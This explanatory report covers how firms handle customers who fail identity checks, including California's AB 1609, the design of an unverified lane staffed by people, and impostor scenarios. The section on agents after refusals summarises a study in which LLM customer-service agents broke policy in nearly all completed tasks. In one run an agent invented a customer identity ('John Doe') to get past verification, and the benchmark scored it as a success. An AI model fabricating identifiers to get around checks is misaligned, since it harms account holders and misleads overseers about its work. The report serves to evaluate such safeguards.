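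AB 1609 does not cover some people who struggle with identity checks. It excludes services that have a free option, which on its face leaves out ordinary Instagram users. It exempts credit bureaus, which a victim of identity theft may urgently need to reach, and hospitals when they communicate about care or billing. It also uses the address on a customer's account to determine whether she lives in California, so it is unclear whether someone without an account is covered.

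The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would make businesses disclose their use of AI and, on request, "immediately" transfer customers to a person in the United States. The bill was introduced on 29 July 2025 and referred to the Senate's commerce committee, according to GovInfo's entry for the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require a single button or command for reaching a person.

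Neither AB 1609 nor the federal bill mentions identity checks. A firm may therefore ask who the customer is, although "immediately" would leave little time for it. They also don't require the employee who answers to change an account for someone who has not shown a right to it. Spain's law also requires companies to follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation when handling personal data in customer service, which is a reason not to give account details to whoever asks.

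PYMNTS reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1609 partly because handling account problems by phone raises security risks. The risk is real, but it is much smaller if the person who answers can't change the account.

### What an agent does after a refusal

A firm might prefer to let the agent serve unverified people itself, with a checker that blocks forbidden actions. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of such a checker. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through the airline and shop tests of τ-bench, for a total of 2,970 runs. The agent acted without a checker in one version, while in another the same model also served as a checker that was given the policy and could reject an action before it took effect. The agent could then revise the action. After three rejections the last attempt went through anyway,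 though this was rare.

| Model and test | Tasks completed, no checker | Tasks completed, with checker | Completed within the rules, no checker | Completed within the rules, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

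The checker lowered task completion by at most 3.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs, and completion rose slightly in three of the four tests. The "tax" in the title is mainly extra computing, because agents with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. But agents broke a rule in nearly all the tasks they completed, with or without the checker.

The most common violation in the shop test was the agent inventing a customer's identity. In one run without a checker, a simulated customer wanted a new delivery address but was reluctant to share her details. She asked whether there was another way to verify, a question a person could have answered. The agent instead looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the test system accepted the lookup and scored the task as a success.

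Sah and colleagues report that the checker caught as many as 94 per cent of forbidden actions, for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop test, but this is hard to reconcile with their other counts. They list 157 interventions in 345 runs with the policy-aware checker, yet about 94 per cent of all that model's shop runs contained an invented or unsupported identifier, so the checker must have missed many of them. The paper proposes code that rejects any identifier that no tool has returned, which seems sounder than using a second model to detect them.

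After nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agent failed to find a permitted alternative and looped or stalled. Larger models may do better, but a customer without proof should not have to depend on the agent to find another option after a refusal. The example firm can use code to offer her a transfer to a person whenever a check fails.

### What happens in the unverified lane

That person works in the unverified lane, where anybody can get an answer and nobody can get into an account.

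| The employee can | Her software does not let her |
|---|---|
| Explain how refunds, deliveries and account recovery work | Open the account |
| Record a report and give the sender a case number | See whether the account exists |
| Start recovery through a contact already on file | See, choose or change that contact |
| Pass an urgent warning to a supervisor | Refund, cancel, redirect or freeze anything |

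To start recovery, the employee types in the account details the sender claims and presses a button. Code looks for a matching account and, if it finds one, sends the recovery message. The employee's screen shows the same reply either way, so she can't reveal whether the details matched an account.

The employee tells the widower which documents the firm needs and where to send them, but not whether his wife had an account. She records the guest's warning about the heater and passes it to whoever handles product safety. She accepts the researcher's report only as plain text, because a link or attachment could be an attack on her. If a caller's life may be in danger, she deals with that first and leaves the account alone.

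The firm bans freezing accounts at a caller's request because anyone could otherwise lock out any customer with a phone call. The ban will seem harsh to someone who is watching a thief spend her money. However, the supervisor can order a freeze based on the firm's own records, for example if the password, email address and phone number all changed within an hour last night.

In Spain, staff would have to answer this lane live, because a call-back does not count as a real-time answer. Firms elsewhere have more freedom, but their customers won't wait long. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 per cent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 28 per cent of that group would wait more than five minutes.

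### The same story from an owner and an impostor

A woman phones and says that she owns account 40117 and that a thief changed its password and phone number last night. She wants the firm to add her new email address and send a reset link there. The employee, who can't tell whether this is true, says she can't add an address but can send a recovery message to a contact the firm already had. The software ignores last night's changes and picks the email address on file since 2023.

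If the caller is the owner, she receives the message. Returning the code gives the firm one piece of evidence, but she needs a second, such as a passkey she still has, before she can set a new password. She gets her account back later than she hoped, without the employee changing anything.

If the caller is an impostor, the message goes to the real owner. It states that somebody has asked to recover the account and tells her how to report it if she didn't. The impostor has learned how recovery works, which the firm publishes anyway, and doesn't know whether account 40117 exists. He can phone again, but each attempt may warn the owner again. (The firm's daily cap on messages to one address keeps him from using them to pester her.)

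This works less well when someone else controls the contacts on file. An owner who has lost her inbox along with her phone may have to wait for a letter to her postal address, and the delay does real damage if the thief has access to the account for a week in the meantime. A customer's former husband who can still read her email and has kept her old phone might pass both steps. The lane is only as good as the recovery process behind it, which may need to include a new identity check for a customer in her position.

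### When an employee wants to make an exception

The lane takes staff time. In the earlier example, the check refused 67 of 1,000 people, 18 of them hostile. If all 67 reach the lane and take six minutes each, the hostile ones use 108 minutes. The firm receives 1,000 requests in about twelve and a half hours, so the hostile ones use about nine of the 120 staff minutes it can spare each hour. The cap on unverified senders will limit an attacker who sends far more requests, but it will also limit honest people who arrive at the same time.

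A caller may also persuade the employee to break the rule. The employee hears a frightened voice and a plausible story, and most people who fail the check are honest, so her sympathy is usually justified. Clorox's allegations about its help desk suggest that a written rule may not stop employees from making exceptions.

Her tools should therefore block the action. When she tries to change an address, the server reads the verification level from the protected field and rejects the change, whatever she has been told. Disabling a button on one screen isn't enough, because she also serves signed-in customers and could search for account 40117 in another window. She should have access to an account only during a verified conversation with its holder. If she transfers the caller, the verification level is transferred too, so her colleague's tools also block the action.

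A supervisor's tools need the same limit, because a persistent impostor will ask for a supervisor. Spain's law lets a dissatisfied customer ask for one during the same conversation.

Some honest customers will have a case for an exception. The firm can allow one if a second employee also approves it, with a written reason and a notice to every contact on file. If each employee alone would grant 10 per cent of improper requests, and they judge independently, both would approve only 1 per cent. Their judgments will not be independent if the second employee has only the first one's account of a desperate caller. The second employee should start from the firm's records and, if any contact on file still works, call it herself.

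The tools cannot stop an employee from revealing something she remembers, such as a customer's address from last week. The firm has to rely on training and on showing staff in the lane as little customer information as possible.
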